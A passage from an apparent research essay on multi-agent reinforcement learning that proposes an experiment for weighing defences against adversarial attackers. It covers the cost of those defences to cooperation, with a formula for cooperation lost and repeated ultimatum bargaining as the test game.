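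### A test that both sides could accept

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure robustness and cooperation in the same victims. They could start from one trained agent and make five versions: one with no defence, one retrained against a known attacker, one trained for the worst case, one trained against rational attackers, and one that learns to recognise different kinds of attacker. Each version, including the undefended one, should get the same amount of further training, since extra training alone may improve an agent, as it seems to have done in StarCraft II.

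New attackers should then train against every finished version, because an attacker left over from an earlier version would show only whether the defence works against a familiar opponent. Separate groups of attackers should train for the own-gain, harm-only, gap and rational-harm aims, since a defence can help against one aim and hurt against another, as R does in the four-action game.

Cooperation needs its own measure. If $\pi_V$ is the undefended version, $\pi_V'$ is the defended one and $\pi_P$ is an ordinary partner, the cooperation lost is

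$$U_V(\pi_P, \pi_V) - U_V(\pi_P, \pi_V')$$

Researchers should average this over partners that neither version has met, including some that are clumsy or follow unusual conventions. A victim that has learned to expect attacks might mistake a clumsy partner for a hostile one, and tests with skilled partners would not reveal this mistake. Researchers should also report the partner's loss, because a cautious victim could protect its own reward at the partner's expense.

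The games should include some harm that the victim can avoid and some that it can't. Repeated ultimatum bargaining would work, since the victim can refuse a bad offer but can't force an attacker to make a good one. If the worst-case victims resisted all four kinds of attacker and lost almost nothing with honest partners, the objection that worst-case training makes victims too cautious would be wrong. If they lost a lot with honest partners, and another version of the victim resisted the own-gain, gap and rational-harm attackers equally well, worst-case training would be worthwhile only where developers have good reason to expect an attacker that prioritizes harm over everything else.
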